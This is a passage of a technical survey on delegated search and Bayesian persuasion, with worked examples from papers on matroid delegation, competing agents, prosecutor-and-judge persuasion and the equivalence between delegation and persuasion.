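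F is now the average value of the best possible set, and B is the highest average value of any fixed set. The gain ratio F/B can fall when more options can be chosen. With ten options that each pay 1 with probability 1/10, the ratio was 6.5 when only one could be chosen. When two can be chosen, B is 0.2 and F is 0.92, so the ratio is 4.6. If the principal accepts only options that pay 1, an agent who likes every option at least a little will choose as many of these as he can, up to two, so she gets all of F.

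For general matroids, Bechtel and Dughmi showed that she can secure a quarter of F. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues raised this to one half in *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (November 2026). To use their rule, she needs to know only the distributions of her own payoffs, which must be independent, and the rule works for any agent who gets a positive payoff from every option. No deterministic rule can guarantee more, because one half is the limit even when she takes a single option.

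In their three-option example, any two options can be chosen together. Option r pays the principal 12 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, while a and b always pay her 1. The agent gets 1 from r and 2 from each of the others. If her only rule is a limit of two options, he always proposes a and b, and she gets 2. Under the new rule, she can reserve one of the two places for r, so that he can propose at most one of a and b. When r pays 12, he proposes it along with a or b, because r is worth 1 to him and its place would otherwise stay empty. She gets 13 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 4, compared with an F of 4.75.

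Naming r and a in advance would also have given her 4, so here the reserved place only brings her back up to B. No deterministic rule does better, because if she accepts the pair a and b, he proposes it even when r pays 12, and if she refuses it, she gets at most 1 whenever r pays nothing. A lottery can do better than B. If she accepts a and b together with probability 0.74, the pair is worth 2.96 to the agent, slightly less than the 3 he gets from a and r, so he still proposes r when it pays 12, and she averages 4.36.

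In general, Abdi and colleagues' rule divides the options into blocks, reserves places for each block and sets a threshold for each. For a block with one place, the threshold t equals the sum of its options' average surpluses above t. In the example, t is 2/3 for the block of a and b, and 2.4 for r, because (12 − 2.4)/4 = 2.4.

This threshold works for the same reason as the median when she takes a single option. If some option in the block clears the threshold t with probability p, the threshold contributes pt to her average and the surpluses contribute at least (1 − p)t, so she averages at least t from the block, whatever p is. Across all the blocks in the example, that adds up to at least about 3.07. F can't exceed twice that, because the thresholds in any possible pair add up to at most 3.07, and so do the average surpluses.

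One half cannot be guaranteed outside matroids. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (2026), published a day later by the same four researchers, shows this in an example with five items and a budget of 3.

| Item | Worth to the agent | Worth to the principal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 one time in three, otherwise nothing | 1 |
| B | 2 | 9 one time in three, otherwise nothing | 2 |
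| E | 4 | always 3 | 2 |
| C | 8 | always 10 | 3 |
| J | almost 0 | 900 one time in a hundred, otherwise nothing | 3 |

The principal gets 10 by naming C in advance. She also gets 10 if her rule accepts C, because the agent then always proposes it. If her rule refuses C, she has to decide whether to accept A and E together when A pays 9, for a total of 12, without seeing whether B would also have paid 9. If she accepts A and E, she gets 12 a third of the time and at most 9 on average otherwise, so at most 10 overall. If she refuses them, the only result better than 9 is A with B when both pay, which gives her 18 one time in nine. She gets at most 9 on average the rest of the time, so again at most 10 overall. No deterministic rule therefore beats the fixed choice, which gives her about 49.5 per cent of F (20.22).

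Abdi and colleagues use a larger, computer-assisted family of examples to lower the limit to 0.48105. This limit also applies to rules that use lotteries and to principals who know the agent's payoffs. Abdi and colleagues also prove that some deterministic rule always secures more than 29/70 of F, or about 0.414. The best earlier guarantee, from Kiarash Banihashem and others, was 0.1098.

The simplest rule they study accepts any set whose total value to the principal meets a single threshold, and it guarantees 0.3 of F. The proof of the 29/70 guarantee considers a much larger family of rules. If every rule in the family fell short on some problem, certain averages in that problem would have to satisfy a long list of inequalities, and an exact computation shows that no numbers satisfy them all. To find a rule that achieves 29/70, the principal can compute what each rule in the family guarantees,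 though this may take a very long time.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Beyond matroids*, studies gamblers who see items one at a time and may keep any set that a downward-closed constraint allows. Even when every value is 0 or 1, no strategy guarantees the gambler a constant share of what a prophet would get, because the gambler must commit to each item before knowing whether the items that go with it will turn up. Delegation can do better because the agent sees all the items before choosing. The principal can require a high total and let the agent find a set that reaches it. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that the equivalence between delegating and gambling holds only for matroids.

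### Several agents propose

A funding agency usually has more than one research group to choose from. In Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin's *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (2023), each agent has his own options and proposes one, the principal takes the proposal she likes best, and the other agents get nothing. Suppose one agent has two options. The first is worth 5 to the principal and he loves it, while the second is worth 9 to her and he likes it a little. If he is the only agent, he proposes the first. If he knows that a rival can offer her 6, he proposes the second, because the first would lose.

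When the agents know one another's options, a principal who takes the best proposal gets at least the second-highest of the agents' best payoffs. She doesn't need to set a threshold or know the distributions. If two agents each have ten options with payoffs uniform between 0 and 1, she gets at least 0.87 on average, compared with 0.95 for F and 0.5 for B. If a single agent had all twenty options and tastes unrelated to hers, she would average only 0.5 by accepting anything. With ten agents and ten options each, she averages at least 0.98, and F is 0.99.

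Competition helps less when good options are rare. Suppose each of n agents has a good option with probability 1/n. If exactly one agent has one, he faces no real rival and may propose something worthless to the principal. The probability that exactly one has a good option is 50 per cent with two agents and 39 per cent with ten. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that when the agents are alike, her average loss compared with F is at most this probability times the largest possible payoff. Their result also requires the agents to be informed about one another. If each sees only his own options, in some cases every agent proposes his worst option for her.

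A principal who knows the distributions can secure nearly all of F without relying on competition between the agents. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, Bechtel and Dughmi (2024) consider k agents with equivalent sets of options, though the options within a set may differ. They prove that a threshold secures all of F except a fraction of order (ln k)/k.

Suppose payoffs are continuous and the principal sets the threshold so that there is a 1/k chance that none of the k agents can clear it. With ten agents, each one fails to clear it with probability 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.79. The agent who has the best option overall therefore has no other acceptable option at least 79 per cent of the time, and he then has to propose the best one. The principal takes it, because no other proposal is better. The threshold reduces her expected payoff by at most a tenth of F, so she gets at least 0.79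 × 0.9, or 71 per cent, of F. With a hundred agents, the same calculation gives 94.5 per cent.

This argument does not depend on the agents fearing one another. Bechtel and Dughmi show that their bounds hold even for agents who want the principal to do as badly as possible and insist only on keeping some chance of being chosen. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from the larger pool of acceptable options and that competition contributes little. As k grows, the principal's gain ratio approaches F/B. They also prove that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than 1/k.

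If the agents differ, one of them may have all the options that are worth anything to the principal. The others then add nothing, and she can again guarantee herself at most half of F.

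## Bayesian persuasion, where the informed side decides what to reveal

In Bayesian persuasion the agent moves first, whereas the principal moves first when she sets a menu or a threshold. The agent, called the *sender*, announces what evidence he will produce in each state. The principal, called the *receiver*, sees the evidence and takes whichever option then looks best to her. The sender controls only how much the evidence reveals. He cannot pay the receiver, change the options, or falsify evidence once it exists.

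*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives several settings in which the principal can believe such an announcement. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol any patients. A customer who tries a limited version of a program sees the result for herself. An agent who is free to say anything is in a weaker position, called cheap talk, because the principal learns only the rough interval in which the truth lies.

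### Recommendations that pay to follow

Whether the evidence is a forensic report or a test drive, the agent can produce the same outcome by replacing each finding with the name of the option the principal would choose after seeing it. If option i was her best choice after each of several findings, it is still her best choice when she knows only that one of them came up. She therefore follows the recommendation, and in every state she ends up with the option she would have chosen after seeing the finding itself.

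She follows it only if it pays. For every option i that the agent ever recommends, and every other option j, the rule must satisfy

E[X_i | he recommends i] ≥ E[X_j | he recommends i].

In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, Dughmi and Xu (2016) have the agent maximise his own average payoff subject to these inequalities. An agent who recommended the same option in every state would tell the principal nothing, so she would choose according to her prior.

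The inequalities also imply that the principal's expected payoff is at least B. Let j be the best fixed option. After each recommendation, the recommended option is worth at least as much to her in expectation as j. Averaged over all recommendations, the recommended option is worth D and j is worth E[X_j] = B, so D ≥ B.

The proof doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Even if the guide wants the traveller to get lost, the worst the guide can do is reveal nothing, and the traveller still arrives half the time.

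### Evidence that leaves the judge no better off

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example, a prosecutor always wants a conviction, while a judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In Dughmi and Xu's version, the defendant is guilty with probability 1/3. If the judge hears no evidence, she acquits and is right 2/3 of the time, so B = 2/3.

If the investigation always uncovered the truth, she would convict a third of defendants and never make a mistake. The prosecutor can do better for himself by designing one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. It then points to guilt in 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of cases, and in half of those the defendant really is guilty. The judge is indifferent, and if she breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favour, she convicts. (If she did not, he would implicate slightly fewer than half of the innocent.)

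She now judges every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones correctly, so she is right in 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of cases. Although she has evidence that bears on every case, she is right exactly as often as she would be without it. F is 1, so her gain ratio is 1 and she gets 2/3 of the full-information payoff.

The judge's payoff, plotted against the probability of guilt, has the same V shape as the traveller's. The prosecutor's evidence moves her belief from a prior of 1/3 to either 0 or 1/2. Both points lie on the left arm of the V, so her average payoff stays the same. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when her belief is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so he gains by raising it to exactly 1/2 as often as possible.

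With Kamenica and Gentzkow's prior of 0.3, the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

D also equals B whenever there are two options and the agent prefers the same one in every state. If the principal would choose his favourite anyway, he says nothing. Otherwise he recommends it in as many states as he can, up to the point where his recommendation leaves her indifferent between the two options. The other option is her best fixed one, and it remains best, or tied for best, whatever he says, so she does no better than if she always chose it.

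A car dealer can influence a customer by choosing what a test drive reveals. Suppose a car's value to her is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and keeping her old car is worth 0.6. If the test drive revealed the car's exact value, she would buy 40 per cent of the time. If it shows only whether the car is worth more than 0.2 to her, then a car that passes is worth 0.6 on average, and she buys 80 per cent of the time. Whether she buys or keeps her old car, she gets 0.6 on average, the same as if she had never visited the dealer. Full information would give her 0.68. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that the dealer gains by telling some customers not to buy, because this makes the others more willing.

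The principal may not benefit when the agent is less able to commit. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) study an agent who runs experiments in private and shows the principal only the results he likes. She doesn't know how many he ran, but he can't forge results and can always run at least one. They prove that he can do as well as with full commitment if she has some response that, in every state, he likes no better than the options he would lead her to choose then. This condition always holds if he ranks the options the same way in every state.

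In their example, a product is good or bad with equal probability, and adopting it pays the buyer 1 if it is good and −3 if it is bad. With commitment, the seller designs a trial that every good product passes and a third of bad ones do. The buyer adopts whatever passes and averages 0, the same as if she never adopted. In a second case, there is an even chance after each trial that the seller can run another, and he shows the buyer a pass if he gets one. In equilibrium he uses a stricter trial, which a bad product passes only a fifth of the time. Over all the trials he might run, a third of bad products still pass at least once, and the buyer again averages 0.

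### Two stocks, and who sets the terms

When interests are more varied, the agent's evidence can agree with the principal's wishes in many states and still leave her at B. In an example from Dughmi and Xu, an investor chooses between two stocks with the help of an adviser. Each stock's short-term return is independently low (0), moderate (slightly more than 1) or high (2), with equal probability, and the investor cares only about that return. The adviser cares about the long term, where a moderate stock is worth 1 to him and any other stock is worth nothing.

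If the small extra margin on moderate stocks is zero, the returns are 0, 1 and 2. Each stock averages 1, so B = 1. The better of the two stocks returns 2 with probability 5/9 and 1 with probability 3/9, so F = 13/9.

If the adviser tells the investor everything, she buys a moderate stock only when it is the better one or ties, and he averages 1/3. He also averages 1/3 if he tells her nothing. His best scheme is to recommend the moderate stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise to recommend a stock at random. She then buys a moderate stock whenever there is one, which is 5/9 of the time. Those purchases return 1, and the random picks return 1 on average, so D = 1. The two stocks' returns add up to 2 on average, so the stock he didn't recommend also averages 1, and she has no reason to disobey.

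Suppose instead that the investor sets the terms, as in delegated search. She announces that she will check the return of the stock the adviser proposes and buy it if the return is positive. He proposes a moderate stock whenever there is one, which gives her 1 with probability 5/9. With probability 3/9, there is no moderate stock but at least one has a high return. He then gets nothing whatever he does, so assume he breaks the tie in her favour and proposes a high one, which gives her 2. If both returns are low, she buys nothing. Her average is 5/9 + 6/9 = 11/9.

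| Arrangement | Investor's average | Adviser's average |
|---|---|---|
| She picks a stock herself (B) | 1 | 1/3 |
| He commits to his best recommendation scheme | 1 | 5/9 |
| She commits to accept only positive returns | 11/9 | 5/9 |
| She sees both returns and chooses (F) | 13/9 | 1/3 |

The adviser gets the same 5/9 whichever of them commits, and the investor gets more when she does. Her advantage depends on how he breaks ties, though, because under his own scheme he could just as well name the better stock whenever neither is moderate, which would raise her average to 11/9 too without lowering his own payoff. To remove the ties, suppose he earns a tiny commission on any sale, and slightly more on low-return stocks than on high-return ones. If he makes the rule, he recommends low-return stocks as often as she will tolerate, and she gets exactly 1. If she makes it, he proposes a high-return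 stock rather than lose the sale, and she gets 11/9. The difference now comes entirely from who makes the rule and her ability to check the one stock he proposes.

If both sides can commit, the principal may do better still. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out in a footnote that full disclosure is then always an equilibrium if some option is worst for the agent in every state. For the prosecutor that option is acquittal, so the judge could vow to acquit unless the evidence leaves no doubt. The prosecutor would then reveal everything and win a third of his cases, since revealing less would win fewer. But the judge would have to acquit a defendant she thought 99 per cent likely to be guilty, and the threat fails if the prosecutor doubts that she would.

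### Agents who have reason to tell her more

The guide with a commission of 1.2 did best by telling the traveller nothing. With any commission below 1, he would do best by telling her which route is open, and she would always arrive. This is also the range in which she can safely let him choose.

The principal can do well when the agent wants her choice to follow the state, even if he always wants a little more than she does. Suppose again that she chooses an amount, her ideal is θ, the agent's is θ + b, and losses are squared. Whatever evidence he provides, she chooses the average of θ given that evidence. His average loss is then b² plus the variance of θ that the evidence leaves unresolved. He cannot change b², so he does best to reveal θ exactly, and she loses nothing however large b is.

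With θ uniform between 0 and 1 and b = 0.5, no menu would bring the principal's expected loss below the 0.083 she gets by fixing the amount herself. Here she gains more from the agent's ability to commit to what he will reveal than from her own ability to commit to a menu. He needs to commit in advance because, once he has learned θ, he would like to exaggerate it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow work out a case in which the agent's ideal choice depends only partly on the state. A lobbyist commissions a study to influence a politician who wants the socially best policy, ω. The lobbyist's group prefers αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed extreme position and α is between 0 and 1. He does best to fund a study that reveals everything if α is above one half, and no study if it is below. How extreme ω* is makes no difference, because the loss it causes him is the same on average whatever the study reveals.

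An informed side whose interests are closer to the decision-maker's doesn't always reveal more. A judge who would convict at a 40 per cent probability of guilt is closer to the prosecutor's wishes than one who requires 50 per cent. If the prior probability of guilt is 1/3, the prosecutor can implicate three quarters of the innocent defendants before the first judge, compared with half before the second.

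Even a weak check can restore part of the gain. Suppose that after the prosecutor has presented his evidence, the judge can run a free test that is right 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Without his evidence, the test would not change her verdict. A positive result would raise the probability of guilt only from 1/3 to 3/7, so she would still acquit.

The prosecutor has to allow for the test, however, because if his evidence raises her belief in guilt only to one half, a negative result leads her to acquit. To be sure of a conviction, he must raise her belief to 0.6, where a negative result leaves her undecided. He can then implicate only a third of the innocent defendants, so she convicts in 5/9 of cases and is right in 7/9 of all cases, up from 2/3. The test never changes her verdict, but it helps her because the prosecutor must provide evidence strong enough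 for her to convict even after a negative result. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method covers this kind of extra information by averaging the agent's payoff at each belief over what the principal may later find.

In delegated search, the principal commits to a threshold in advance and checks the proposed option itself. This allows Kleinberg and Kleinberg to guarantee her half of F from any agent when payoffs are independent and never negative.

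*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) shows that competition between two agents can be enough to give the principal the entire informational surplus. In one example, a policymaker must adopt a policy or keep the status quo, and the policy is equally likely to be good or bad. An expert knows which it is. He shares her preferences with a small probability ε, and otherwise wants the policy adopted whether or not it is good. A lone expert can commit to recommend the policy whenever he is biased. She follows his advice and is right with probability 1/2 + ε/2.

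Suppose two such experts each announce what they will reveal before they learn anything. The policymaker picks one based on the announcements and hears only him. In every equilibrium she learns the truth and chooses correctly, however small ε is. If the expert she is about to pick holds anything back, his rival can offer the same information plus a little more truth in the cases where the rival agrees with her. She prefers the new offer, and so does the rival, who gives up nothing in the cases where he is biased, so she never picks an offer that hides something in equilibrium.

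The result depends on several conditions. Whatever one expert knows about himself and the policymaker's interests, there must be some chance that the other expert agrees with her. If ε is exactly 0, both experts can recommend the policy every time, and she is right half the time. The experts must also honour the announcements she chooses between, and she must hear only one expert. If she hears both, there is an equilibrium in which every biased expert recommends the policy, because neither expert gains by offering more information when she will hear the other anyway. When ε is 0.01, she is right only 51 per cent of the time in that equilibrium.

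The experts may be worse off when they can commit. In another of the paper's examples, two lobbyists who compete in this way each get the outcome they want 40 per cent of the time, but could each get it 50 per cent of the time if neither could commit.

### Persuasion when options arrive one at a time

Researchers have proved two kinds of prophet inequality for persuasion, and they protect opposite sides.

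In *Prophet Inequalities for Bayesian Persuasion*, Hahn, Hoefer and Smorodinsky study a recruiter (the agent) who advises an employer (the principal) on job candidates arriving one at a time. The recruiter sees what each candidate is worth to himself and to the employer, then recommends hiring or not, and she decides at once. The paper proves that he can secure at least half of what he would get if he could see all the candidates before advising her. This result assumes that the employer can always fall back on someone, such as her current employee, who is worth at least as much to her as any candidate is on average. If the candidates are independent draws from one distribution, the recruiter's guaranteed share rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, under a simple scheme that Dughmi and Xu designed for an agent who sees everything at once.

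The guarantee gives the employer no more than B. In the recruiter's scheme, the candidates he recommends are worth at least as much to her on average as her fallback, because otherwise she would ignore him, but he doesn't have to offer more than that.

If she has no such fallback, he may get nothing. Suppose the first candidate is worth 1 to the employer and 0 to the recruiter. With probability 1/2, the second is worth almost 2 to her and 1 to him, and otherwise it is worthless to both. A recruiter who could see ahead would tell her when to wait, and she would average almost 1.5. One who can't see ahead has nothing to tell her in the first round, so she takes the first candidate, which gives her 1 and him 0. The recruiter's ignorance of later options leaves both worse off, although they agree about the second candidate.

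In *Intrinsic Robustness of Prophet Inequality to Strategic Reward Signaling*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2024) bound the principal's payoff. The principal is an investor who visits start-ups one after another. Each founder controls what she learns about his firm and wants only to be chosen. Before the visits, the investor announces a threshold and commits to taking the first firm whose expected value, given what its founder reveals, reaches that threshold.

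Each founder responds by grouping his good outcomes together so that their average just meets the threshold. If a firm's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.8, he reveals only whether the value is above 0.6. He then passes 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, and the investor gets 0.8 on average when he passes. If he always revealed the exact value, firms that passed would average 0.9.

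Tang and colleagues prove that a threshold of half of F still guarantees the investor at least (1 − 1/e)/2 of F, or about 32 per cent, for any independent non-negative values. The same threshold guarantees half of F if the founders hide nothing. When all the values come from the same distribution, a different threshold guarantees half of F whether or not the founders hide anything. The investor can also guarantee herself at least B by announcing B as her threshold, because the firm with the highest average will then pass without revealing anything, and no firm can pass with an average below B.

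When the firms' values have identical distributions, the founders' concealment need not leave the investor worse off if she sets her threshold to allow for it. If values are uniform and her threshold is 0.86, each founder reveals only whether his firm is above 0.72, and the firms that pass average 0.86. She would do equally well with honest founders by accepting any firm above 0.72. With ten firms, she averages about 0.83 either way, compared with a B of 0.5 and an F of 0.91. When the distributions differ, one threshold produces a different cutoff for each founder, and she can't always make up for the concealment by adjusting the threshold.

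### How delegation and persuasion turn out to be the same problem

In *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019) prove that the problem of choosing which decisions to allow someone has the same mathematical structure as the problem of choosing what to let them learn. Their theorem applies when states and decisions lie on a line and the chooser's preferred decision rises with the state. On the persuasion side, it covers *monotone* schemes, which either reveal the state exactly or group it with neighbouring states, as school grades group nearby scores.

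Their proof uses a third problem, which a used-car inspection illustrates. A buyer wants a car only if its quality, between 0 and 1, exceeds a standard known only to her. The inspector sets boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, which divide cars into three grades. In one arrangement, she picks a boundary and he tells her whether the car is above it. In the other, he tells her the car's grade. If her standard is 0.4, she picks 0.3 in the first arrangement and buys if the car is above it. In the second, she buys if the car is in the middle or top grade. Her purchases are the same under both arrangements, for every standard and every set of boundaries.

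The first arrangement is delegation, because a buyer with private information picks from a list of points that someone else drew up, and the second is persuasion. The list of permitted points in the delegation problem corresponds to the grade boundaries in the persuasion problem, and the state and the decision swap roles. For every delegation problem of this type, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk construct a persuasion problem in which each list gives the designer the same average payoff, up to a change of scale and a constant, so the best list is the same in both.

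Because persuasion and delegation are equivalent problems, researchers can apply results about one to the other. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk apply a theorem about persuasion to a regulator who controls a monopolist's prices without knowing his costs. When demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, a simple price cap is best, and the cap should be higher if the monopolist can leave the market. The published version, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2025), extends the equivalence to rules that involve chance. Curello and Sinander (2026), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, find conditions under which a change in the sender's payoff leads him to reveal more. Because revealing more corresponds to allowing more discretion, they also identify when a principal should give an agent more freedom.

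The theorem does not rank delegation and persuasion for a given principal, because the equivalent problem has different payoffs from the original. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk also compare the two with the payoffs held fixed. Suppose θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the chooser wants to match it. If he learns only whether θ is above 1/3, he chooses 2/3 when it is and 1/6 when it isn't. If he sees θ exactly but faces a menu of only 1/6 and 2/3, he switches at 5/12, halfway between them. A designer who wants 1/6 when θ is below 1/3 and 2/3 when it is above can get exactly that by controlling information, but not with any menu. If she wants the switch at 5/12 instead, the menu gives her exactly what she wants and no information scheme can.

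The theorem also matches the uninformed principal who designs the menu in delegation with the informed sender who designs the evidence in persuasion. A result about what the best menu is worth to a principal therefore becomes one about what the best evidence is worth to a sender. The agent who picks from the menu corresponds to the receiver, and Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk show that their average payoffs also match, up to a constant.
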